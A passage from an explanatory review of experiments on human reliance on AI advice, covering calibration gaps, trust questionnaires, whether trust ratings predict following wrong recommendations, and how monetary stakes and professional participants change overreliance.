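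*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) builds on this framework and stresses that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for how little people know when they decide. It also notes that researchers need independent answers from people and from the AI on a representative set of cases, and adding planted errors makes a set unrepresentative.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) considers people who can pay for more information after they see the advice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having an infection. A test would tell her for certain, and she considers its cost equal to a 20% risk of a wrong diagnosis. Without the test, she would have a 40% risk of being wrong, so she orders it. If an AI's advice instead leaves her 90% sure, one way or the other, her risk of being wrong is only 10%, so she skips the test. Her accuracy falls from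 100% to 90%, but by her own reckoning she is better off, because she considers a 10% risk of being wrong better than the cost of the test.

If a doctor skips a test after sensibly weighing the pros and cons, an experiment would still record her mistakes as overreliance, and perhaps as automation bias. If she skips it because she underestimates the danger of a missed infection, she has made a mistake, but researchers can't tell that from her final answers alone. The paper therefore recommends recording what information people look up as well as what they finally decide.

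### Three errors are still three errors

Researchers usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger group and calculate how much the result might change with other participants. They should do the same for the cases, because they want to know how people respond to AI errors in general, not just to the ones they planted.

Suppose 300 people each see the same three planted errors, and 20% follow one of them, 50% another and 80% the third. The average is 50%. If researchers treat the people as a sample but not the errors, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. But the follow rate depends heavily on the error, so three different errors might have given an average of 30% or 70%. Recruiting 3,000 people would make the estimate for these three errors more precise, but it wouldn't show how often people follow other errors.

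The next table shows how much the number of errors matters if follow rates vary from error to error as much as in this example and the average is always 50%.

| Planted errors | 95% confidence interval for the average follow rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 29% to 71% |
| 30 | 39% to 61% |

With only three errors, the interval covers every possible value. A randomised comparison such as Qazi and colleagues' first trial can still show the effect of the three errors it used, but the 14-point difference might have been much larger or smaller with three different errors.

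Researchers can test many errors while showing each person only a few. They could write 30 and show each participant a random three, so that participants have no more reason to become suspicious than in a study with only three errors. Gaube and colleagues did this on a small scale, showing each physician only two of the experiment's eight wrong diagnoses. With this design, researchers need a statistical model that allows for differences between cases as well as between people.

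Using more errors doesn't help if they are all of an unusual kind. Where a real AI exists, researchers could randomly sample its actual mistakes. The average follow rate would then estimate how often people would accept that system's mistakes under the experiment's conditions.

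## How do studies measure how reliable people think the AI is?

To find out whether people overtrust an AI, researchers need to know what people think of it as well as what they do, and people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. The table gives five kinds of question. The first two wordings are invented, and the other three appear in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025).

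| What researchers want to know | Sample wording | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| **How often is the AI right?** | "Out of 100 recommendations, how many do you think are correct?" | 0 to 100 |
| **Is this recommendation right?** | "How likely is it that this recommendation is correct?" | 0% to 100% |
| **How reliable is the AI?** | "The system is reliable." | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
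| **How much do people trust it?** | "I can trust the system." | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| **Would they act on its advice?** | "I would follow the system's recommendation." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |

Someone can give five different answers about an AI and its advice without contradicting themselves. Suppose an AI advises Hana to have a doctor look at a mole on her arm. She thinks the AI is right about 80% of the time, but puts the chance that it is right about her mole at 95% because a nurse once told her the same thing. She rates its reliability at only 4 out of 7 because she expects better than 80% from anything medical. She rates her trust at 3 because she suspects the company of selling her data. Yet she gives a 7 for following the advice because seeing a doctor will take only an hour.

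Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 American adults in an online experiment whether a fictional patient should take the advice. Asking what participants would do themselves could get different answers, since someone might urge a stranger to be careful but take the same risk herself.

### Which answers researchers can check

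If Hana says the AI is right 80% of the time, researchers can count how often it was right and compare the two figures. The difference is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

Suppose the AI was right in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. Hana estimates 80%, so her gap is 80 − 70 = +10 percentage points and she overtrusts it. Ivan, who saw the same cases, estimates 60%. His gap is −10 points, so he trusts it too little. Their average gap is zero even though both are wrong, so researchers need to report how much people's estimates vary as well as the average.

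In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students who heard nothing about the AI's accuracy thought, on average, that it was right 77.7% of the time. The true figure was 83.3%, so they underestimated it by 5.6 points.

Researchers can also check the probabilities people give to individual recommendations, but they need many recommendations to do so. If a participant gives one recommendation an 80% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, she may still have judged it well, because she allowed for a 20% chance of error. But if she gives 80% to each of 50 recommendations and only 30 (60%) are right, she has overestimated their reliability by 20 percentage points.

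A rating of 5 out of 7 can't show overtrust by itself because it doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. One person may give a 5 to an AI she thinks is right 95% of the time, and another may give a 5 to an AI he thinks is right 70% of the time. Converting the rating to a percentage doesn't help, because the person didn't estimate how often the AI is right. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, but the scale starts at 1, and 5 is 67% of the way from 1 to 7.

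Such ratings are still useful for comparisons. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to an AI that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60%, and both groups rate their AI 5 on average. If the groups use the scale the same way, at least one has misjudged its AI. But the ratings don't show whether people overtrust the worse AI, undertrust the better one, or both.

### Can readers tell when a language model is right?

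In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In their first experiment, 122 people recruited online each judged answers to 40 questions, shown with the model's explanations. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

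The researchers could also compare people's estimates with the probabilities the language model assigns to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. In one illustration in the paper, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, while a person who reads its confident explanation puts the chance that the answer is correct at 95%.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how far off the probabilities were by sorting them into bands and comparing the average probability in each band with the share of answers that were right. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. They also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50%.

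| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average error, people's estimates** | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| **Average error, model's own probabilities** | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| **Right answer rated higher, people** | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| **Right answer rated higher, model** | 75% | 75% | 78% |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations. The average error doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low, but the detailed results show that most of the error on the exam questions came from overestimates. On the trivia questions, people's average error was only slightly larger than the model's.

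Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" differently, to mean the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence. By that definition, people could have a gap of zero and still overestimate the model if the model's confidence was also too high.

The choice of questions also affects how much people seem to overtrust the AI. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who estimated its accuracy at 80% would overestimate it by 17 points in the experiment but underestimate it by 5 points on the larger sample. Question selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of the full set of exam questions and 50% of those selected. Participants may still have expected higher accuracy because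 chatbots had answered their easier, everyday questions well.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. People gave lower probabilities when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". They also gave higher probabilities when the explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is another reason to match right and wrong advice in length.

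Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, people's average error fell from 26.4 points to 15.0. However, the researchers got this figure by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match, rather than by showing matched explanations to a new group. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error fell only to 20.3 points. Better estimates did not lead to more correct answers on the exam questions, probably because participants knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

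### Trust questionnaires

Many researchers ask about trust in an AI in general rather than about its accuracy. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and turned them into 12 statements. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Participants rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

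McGrath and colleagues tested whether the scale works for modern AI. In their first study, 270 Americans recruited online each read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or an app that diagnoses illnesses. The AI had performed well in half the stories and badly in the other half. In the bad version of the phone-plan story, the assistant's top choice had poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months.

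| Average trust score (1 to 7) | AI performed badly | AI performed well |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-driving car** | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| **Phone-plan assistant** | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| **Medical app** | 2.66 | 4.66 |

A second study, with another 270 people, varied the AI's honesty instead of its performance. In one story, the phone-plan assistant put companies that had paid for a better position at the top of its list without telling the customer. Dishonesty lowered trust scores by 1.65 to 2.26 points. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the AI, though such ratings may not match behaviour.

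The scale can distinguish a better AI from a worse one, but even a questionnaire that validly measures trust may be unable to detect overtrust. McGrath and colleagues' stories gave no accuracy figures, so their results can't show whether 4.66 is too high a score for the medical app that performed well, or 2.66 for the one that performed badly.

It is also unclear whether the scale measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. McGrath and colleagues found that the answers fell into two related groups, one for the favourable statements and one for the unfavourable ones. People may trust and distrust an AI at the same time, as when someone thinks a navigation app is accurate but suspects it of tracking her. But McGrath and colleagues could not rule out that people simply respond differently to negatively worded statements. One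 statement, "I am familiar with the system", was only weakly related to the others, perhaps because people can be familiar with a system they don't trust.

The 12-question scale takes too long to answer repeatedly, so McGrath and colleagues selected three statements for a short form, about confidence, reliability and trust. They tested it on the phone-plan stories in two more studies, with 182 and 180 people. In the study that varied the assistant's performance, the bad assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short form, while the good one averaged 5.05 and 5.22. The bad assistant may have scored higher on the full scale because it includes questions about deception and harm, and an assistant can give a poor recommendation without being dishonest.

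Different people answered the two versions, but they read the same stories. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean the same thing on both scales, even though both run from 1 to 7. Comparing scores across studies is even harder because researchers use so many scales. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30, along with many single questions that researchers wrote for their own experiments.

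### Ratings of inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used agreement scales to study medical advice in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which NEJM AI published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classified 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

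In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten randomly chosen answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Called the answer valid** | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| **Trustworthy (1 to 5)** | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| **Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5)** | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| **Would follow the advice (1 to 5)** | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

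People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy answers slightly less trustworthy than the accurate AI answers, but that difference could be due to chance. This is worrying because a reader who can't tell a good medical answer from a poor one may act on the poor one.

But the results are weaker evidence of overtrust than the titles suggest. A physician's "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation. An answer with three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" counted as low-accuracy, even though no physician had called it inaccurate. A reader who finds such an answer valid isn't necessarily mistaken.

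The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were judging. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to judge answers without telling them the source, and found no clear difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, had rated the AI's answers lower. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but some answers may have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew an AI had written them.

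Readers' ratings didn't measure trust in AI itself, because the readers didn't know that an AI was involved. For the question about following the advice, the researchers told them to imagine that they were asking their doctor. In another experiment, with 100 people, Shekar and colleagues randomly labeled the answers with a source. Readers trusted accurate AI answers less when the label named an AI (an average rating of 4.10) than when it named a doctor (4.55).

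The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison for the AI's. Participants found them harder to understand, and one printed in the paper is full of typing errors, so the ratings may partly reflect how well an answer was written. Landrum and colleagues found a similar problem with credibility ratings. Their participants rated surprising advice as less credible than advice that fitted common expectations, although both were accurate. The difference was larger when the patient had chest pain than when she wanted to lower her cholesterol.

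Shekar and colleagues' experiment shows that lay readers did not clearly give lower ratings to answers that physicians doubted. To measure how much the readers overestimated the accuracy of those answers, the researchers would have had to ask them for the probability that each answer was accurate, and compare it with the verdicts of physicians who didn't know the source.

### When to ask

Researchers can ask for a rating after every case, only at the end, or both. Landrum and colleagues asked about the credibility of the advice after each of their three cases, and about the competence and goodwill of its source after the last one. Ratings after each case show which errors people found convincing. A rating at the end measures their overall opinion, but it depends on what they remember, and an earlier period of poor performance can still lower it, as it did for Peters and Scharlau's participants.

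The two kinds of rating can differ. Someone might give each of ten recommendations a 90% chance of being right because each seemed convincing when she read it, then say at the end that about seven were right. Her average gap would be 20 points larger by the first method than by the second.

It also matters whether people rate the advice before or after deciding what to do. People who decide first may adjust their rating to justify the decision. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study may have done this, since they rated the AI's ability after choosing a mark. Asking for the rating first may change the decision, because asking how likely a recommendation is to be right reminds people that it could be wrong, which may act as a mild warning.

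McGrath and colleagues note, without testing the size of the effect, that a 12-item questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence that work, which is one reason researchers usually leave it until the end. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that the AI was right before giving their own answers to the exam questions, and 82% of those answers matched the AI's. The share might have been higher if nobody had asked them to think about the AI's accuracy first.

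To test whether asking for reliability ratings changes how people use the AI's advice, researchers can ask a randomly chosen half of the participants for ratings during the task and the other half only afterwards. If both halves follow wrong advice equally often, asking during the task probably had little effect. If those asked during the task follow wrong advice less often, the other half's decisions are a better guide to how people behave in workplaces where nobody asks for ratings.

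## Do reliability ratings predict what people do?

In the experiments so far, people who rate an AI as more reliable generally follow its advice more, but people who give it a low rating often follow it anyway. Asking for ratings costs much less than planting errors and recording who follows them, so if ratings predicted behaviour well, a hospital could use a short questionnaire to find out which staff are likely to accept wrong advice.

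Ratings can predict behaviour in three senses. A nurse who trusts AI more than her colleagues do may also accept more of its advice. She may accept more of it on days when her own trust is high, or accept the particular recommendations she rates highest. Any of these can be true without the others, and researchers need different data to test each one.

### Lower ratings, but half the errors accepted

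*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which were right in ten cases and wrong by design in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated on the same screen, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Their trust score was the average of the three ratings. After each case they learned whether the recommendation was right, and they gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

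Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. Their trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjusting for factors such as how hard they found the case. In one of the two groups, the average trust score fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth, which had the first wrong recommendation, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it.

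Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily mean people will reject it. That is true of the averages, but they don't show that anyone accepted advice they distrusted. Acceptance fell along with trust, from 83.5% of right recommendations to 50% of wrong ones. Suppose participants gave an average score of 5.0 to the recommendations they accepted and 2.7 to those they rejected. Right recommendations would then average about 4.6 and wrong ones about 3.9, the same 0.77-point difference as in the published averages. Those averages could therefore occur even if people's ratings closely matched their individual decisions.

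To find out, researchers would have to compare each rating with the decision on the same recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a person's trust led to their decision, but they have a trust score for all 1,428 recommendations and a decision for all but 50. This comparison would make the ratings look more predictive than they are, because one of the three rating questions asked participants how likely they were to act on the advice, just after they had accepted or rejected it.

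Participants' general trust in AI, which they rated before the first case, had no clear relationship with their trust in individual recommendations. But that trust was about 0.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of how much they wanted to use AI at work. The analysis included both measures at once, so the estimate for wanting to use AI may include some of the effect of general trust.

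All 50 missing decisions came from the group that had 45 seconds for each case. Choudhury and colleagues counted them as rejections, assuming that anyone who trusted a recommendation enough to act on it would have accepted it in time.

| | Missing decisions counted as rejections | Missing decisions left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations accepted** | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| **Right recommendations rejected** | 16.5% | 13.2% |

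The choice hardly affects the figure for overreliance, but it makes underreliance look noticeably worse. Participants answered every trust question on those screens, although the question they left blank came first, so running out of time may not be the whole explanation.

The sample has weaknesses too. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked that they were nurses or physicians. The analysis includes 68 of the 113 people who took part, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were ineligible and how many hadn't finished. Nurses don't usually make all of these diagnoses on their own, so some participants were doing an unfamiliar task.

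The cases may explain part of the difference in trust. Gaube and colleagues varied which X-rays came with wrong advice, but here the same cases always came with wrong advice, and the order was fixed. If those cases happened to be more confusing, participants might have given right advice on them lower ratings too. Some of the answers may also be out of date, because ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference and only one physician gave them an expert review.

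### A correlation that changes sign

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people recruited online to imagine that they published fact-checks. An AI predicted whether each of eight claims was true and stated how certain it was. For each claim, participants chose to use the prediction or do more research, and they could open two documents on which the AI had based its answer. They used 73% of the right predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. At the end, they rated ten statements about the AI, covering qualities such as competence and honesty.

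Trust and use of the AI's predictions had a correlation of 0.425, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the same figure and probably describes the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

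One group of participants saw explanations of the AI's verdicts, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw none. Warren and colleagues also report the correlation within each group, and all three are negative (−0.17, −0.35 and −0.35). Taken at face value, these correlations mean that people who trusted the AI more used its predictions less.

Warren and colleagues' positive and negative correlations can't all be right, because their groups were too similar for combining them to reverse the sign. Such a reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, could happen if one group had a much better AI and so trusted it more and used it more. The correlation between trust and use could then be positive overall even if it was negative within every group. But the average trust scores in Warren and colleagues' groups were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and the groups used between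 52% and 58% of the predictions. Differences this small could change the overall correlation by only about 0.01.

The paper doesn't explain the contradiction. The three negative figures average −0.29, the same as the correlation it reports between trust and how often people used the documents. Warren and colleagues may have reported the group figures for the documents by mistake, in which case the 0.425 would stand. This is only a guess, and confirming it would require checking the data.

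Even if 0.425 is correct, it doesn't show that trust made people follow the AI. Participants rated their trust after all eight decisions, so those who had used the predictions often may have given higher ratings to be consistent. Some of the trust statements, such as one about feeling comfortable acting on the AI's information, were also close to questions about reliance. The figure combines right and wrong predictions, so it can't show whether people with more trust were more likely to be misled.

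### Trust after one decision and reliance on the next

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided the timing problem by asking about trust before the decision they wanted to predict. They recruited 60 people with at least an undergraduate degree to answer science questions, and 20 doctors to diagnose written cases. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

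Srinivasan and Thomason looked at the problems where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 26% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors therefore accepted more advice, both good and bad, when their trust was higher. In signal detection terms, the ratings seem to reflect c, a person's general readiness to accept advice, more than her ability to tell good advice from bad.

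The doctors still resisted about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, so a high rating doesn't mean someone will accept an error. The figures are also imprecise because the AI was wrong in only about 29% of cases. The 20 doctors together saw at most about 170 wrong diagnoses, and some of those matched the doctor's own first answer.

Across the two groups of laypeople and the doctors, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations can't be compared directly with Warren and colleagues' 0.425, because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them differently. They grouped decisions by the trust rating that came before them, worked out how often people switched in each group, and correlated those averages with the ratings. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual decisions, as these invented figures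 show.

| Trust rating | Decisions | Switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 100 | 70 |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the ratings is 1. Across the 300 individual decisions, the correlation is only 0.33. Guessing each decision from the ratings would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

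The averages also combine decisions from different people. Someone who knows little science may trust the AI more than others do and also switch to its answers more often, even if her trust never changes. The correlations therefore don't show that a person relies more on the AI after her own trust rises.

In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI added reasons why its own answer might be wrong whenever a participant's trust rating rose above 8. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and worked better than adding such reasons every time. The ratings therefore seem useful for identifying when people need a warning. But the researchers didn't change people's trust directly, so they can't tell whether high trust caused the overreliance.

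They also tried the reverse, estimating trust from how people had interacted with the AI. None of their methods could accurately identify when trust was high or low. If ratings and individual decisions matched as closely as a correlation of 0.9 suggests, this should have been easier.

### Preferring a human adviser but using the AI's advice

In a 2026 study from City St George's, University of London, more than 1,250 people made investment decisions with real money at stake. The Ukrainian news report *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), published by Ракурс, describes the method. Participants first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser and could change their decision.

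Most participants reported disliking AI and preferring a human adviser, but the researchers found no difference in how far human and AI advice moved their decisions. The researchers compare this to learning styles, where someone may prefer watching a video but learn better from a text.

The experiments build on earlier work by the same group, Musso and Kappes (2023), which describes two investment experiments, one with 138 people making 32 rounds of decisions and the other with 578 people making 26. The 2026 study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, may include some or all of these 716 people, so the earlier experiments aren't necessarily independent support for it.

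A saver may also prefer a human adviser even if she thinks the AI is accurate, because she can ask a human questions and knows whom to blame if she loses money. These reasons matter much less once she has a recommendation and must decide how much to invest. The study therefore shows that people's preference between advisers is a poor guide to how much they will use the advice, but it is weaker evidence about reliability ratings.

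Other evidence suggests that people prefer human advisers. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. The equal influence found in the London experiments may therefore not hold for other kinds of advice.

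Advice that influences people may well improve their decisions, so equal influence isn't overreliance either. In an experiment by the University of Bayreuth (2026), people chose an investment provider either alone or with advice from an AI chatbot or a human adviser, and the researchers made the advice either correct or biased. AI advice could help substantially, but only when it was correct. If people who dislike AI are influenced as much as everyone else, their dislike won't protect them from wrong advice.

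### Why people follow advice they rate poorly

A person's overall rating of an AI may be a poor predictor of whether they accept a particular recommendation. A doctor may give a low rating to an AI that is right only 60% of the time, but still accept a recommendation that fits the patient's symptoms. This could weaken the link between ratings and decisions in Warren and colleagues' study, where each person rated the AI once for all eight claims. It can't explain a gap between ratings and decisions in Choudhury and colleagues' data, because their participants rated every recommendation separately.

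People may also doubt the AI but doubt themselves more. Suppose a nurse thinks a recommendation has a 55% chance of being right and her own best guess only 35%. She may give the recommendation a low trust rating and then sensibly accept it. This pattern fits the students in Jones and colleagues' study, who rated an assistant 2.5 out of 7 but often followed it on questions they were very unsure about.

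In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants' trust scores were about 0.5 points lower on cases they found harder, and they probably doubted themselves most on those cases too. If they accepted the AI's advice no less often on those cases, self-doubt would be a likely reason. Srinivasan and Thomason could test this more directly, since they asked people how confident they were in their own answer before showing them the AI's. If self-doubt is the reason, people with less confidence in themselves should switch to the AI's answer more often than others with the same trust rating.

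Another possibility is that people suspect an error but don't think checking is worth the effort. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the group with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and the group with no time limit accepted 49.5%. The similar rates seem to be evidence against this explanation, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two groups read different cases.

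Srinivasan and Thomason ran a better test with the science questions. They made some participants, when their trust was high, wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their final answer. These participants made fewer mistakes about when to rely on the AI than those who could answer immediately. This is consistent with people having accepted advice to save time, although the pause may also have worked as a warning.

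Warren and colleagues made checking easy by putting the documents one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies they cite, where people had to follow links to other websites, only 10% to 28% clicked. But every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong predictions people would have used without them.

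Convenience can also affect whether people ask a person or an AI. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often asked the AI instead because it was available at night and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should". This is weak evidence, because the students were few and were describing their own habits. They could also ask an AI often without accepting its wrong answers.

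Finally, ratings and decisions are both noisy. One person's 5 may be another's 3, and someone who accepts a recommendation today might reject it tomorrow. Noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of decisions)

Here reliability means the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. If the true correlation between ratings and behavior is 0.7 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.42. With eight decisions per person, as in Warren and colleagues' study, chance could easily reduce the reliability of the behavioral measure to 0.6.

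In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants gave very similar answers to the three trust questions, but this shows only consistency within one screen. Researchers could estimate the noise in ratings and decisions by repeating a few cases later in the session and measuring how much the answers change.

The published averages can't show how much each explanation contributes, but one experiment could separate most of them. For each case, researchers would ask people how likely their own answer is to be right and how likely the AI's is. They would also randomly vary whether the evidence is quick or slow to check, and repeat some cases. If someone thinks her own answer is more likely to be right but accepts the AI's anyway, self-doubt can't be the reason. If people do this less often when checking takes one click, effort is probably part of the explanation. If someone accepts the advice but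 rejects it when the case is repeated, her first decision may have been little more than chance.

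## Do real stakes, real tools and professional participants change the result?

Participants in online surveys usually lose nothing by following wrong advice. They read whatever advice the researchers show them, and they may have no training in the task. A doctor at work has a patient to worry about, years of experience and often a choice about whether to use the AI at all. Several recent experiments change one or two of these conditions, which gives some idea of how much each one matters.

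### Money for right answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that a real language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some participants could see the model's answers, and others had no AI. In the first experiment the model answered live but failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers later used its recorded wrong answers.

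In the first two experiments, nobody gained or lost money. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. Those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 added a reminder of the payments to every question, and Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

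| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2: declined** | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| **Study 2: right** | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| **Study 3: declined** | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| **Study 3: right** | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| **Study 4: declined** | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Study 4: right** | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three studies. In Study 2, it also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100.

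Payments removed only roughly a quarter of the AI's harm to accuracy. On average, the AI lowered the share of right answers by about 18 percentage points without payments and 13 points with them. Payments did not clearly weaken the AI's effect on how often participants declined to answer. In Study 3, the AI lowered the share of declined questions by 30 points without payments and 33 points with them.

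Participants lost money because of this. At Study 3's average rates, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The payments seem to have worked mainly by making people use the AI less. In Study 3, participants asked for its answer to an average of 5.3 of the six questions without payments and 4.5 with them. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so it isn't clear how participants avoided some of the errors.

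Participants didn't know that the AI's answers were usually wrong, so relying on it may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out. When the researchers put the questions to three leading chatbots, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. It isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know the colour of a film uniform. The experiments therefore show how much damage unexpected errors can do, but not that people trusted the AI more than they had reason to. If the AI had been right, the same fall in "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement.

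The scoring may also exaggerate the damage. One question was about which vehicle a character drives, and the answer key accepted "a car". Someone guessing without AI could get credit for that vague answer, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" presumably could not. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer. A participant in a hurry may leave the box blank when she has no AI and copy the AI's answer when she has one, without ever judging whether she knows enough to answer.

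Ten cents is also a poor substitute for the stakes in a hospital. The sums were large relative to the basic payment of £0.30, but nobody risked a patient's health or a career. Professional stakes may even have the opposite effect, because a doctor who overrules the hospital's system and turns out to be wrong may find her decision harder to defend than if she had followed it.

Researchers have also tried raising the imagined stakes. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had participants judge whether targets in a simulated drone mission were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, both in a laboratory and online. Whether the laboratory robot was in the room or on a screen made no detectable difference. Participants therefore often followed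 random advice even when the imagined stakes were life and death, though they knew that nobody would actually die.

### Choosing whether to ask

In many jobs, people decide for themselves whether to consult an AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants this choice in a university laboratory. All 359 participants tried to solve seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

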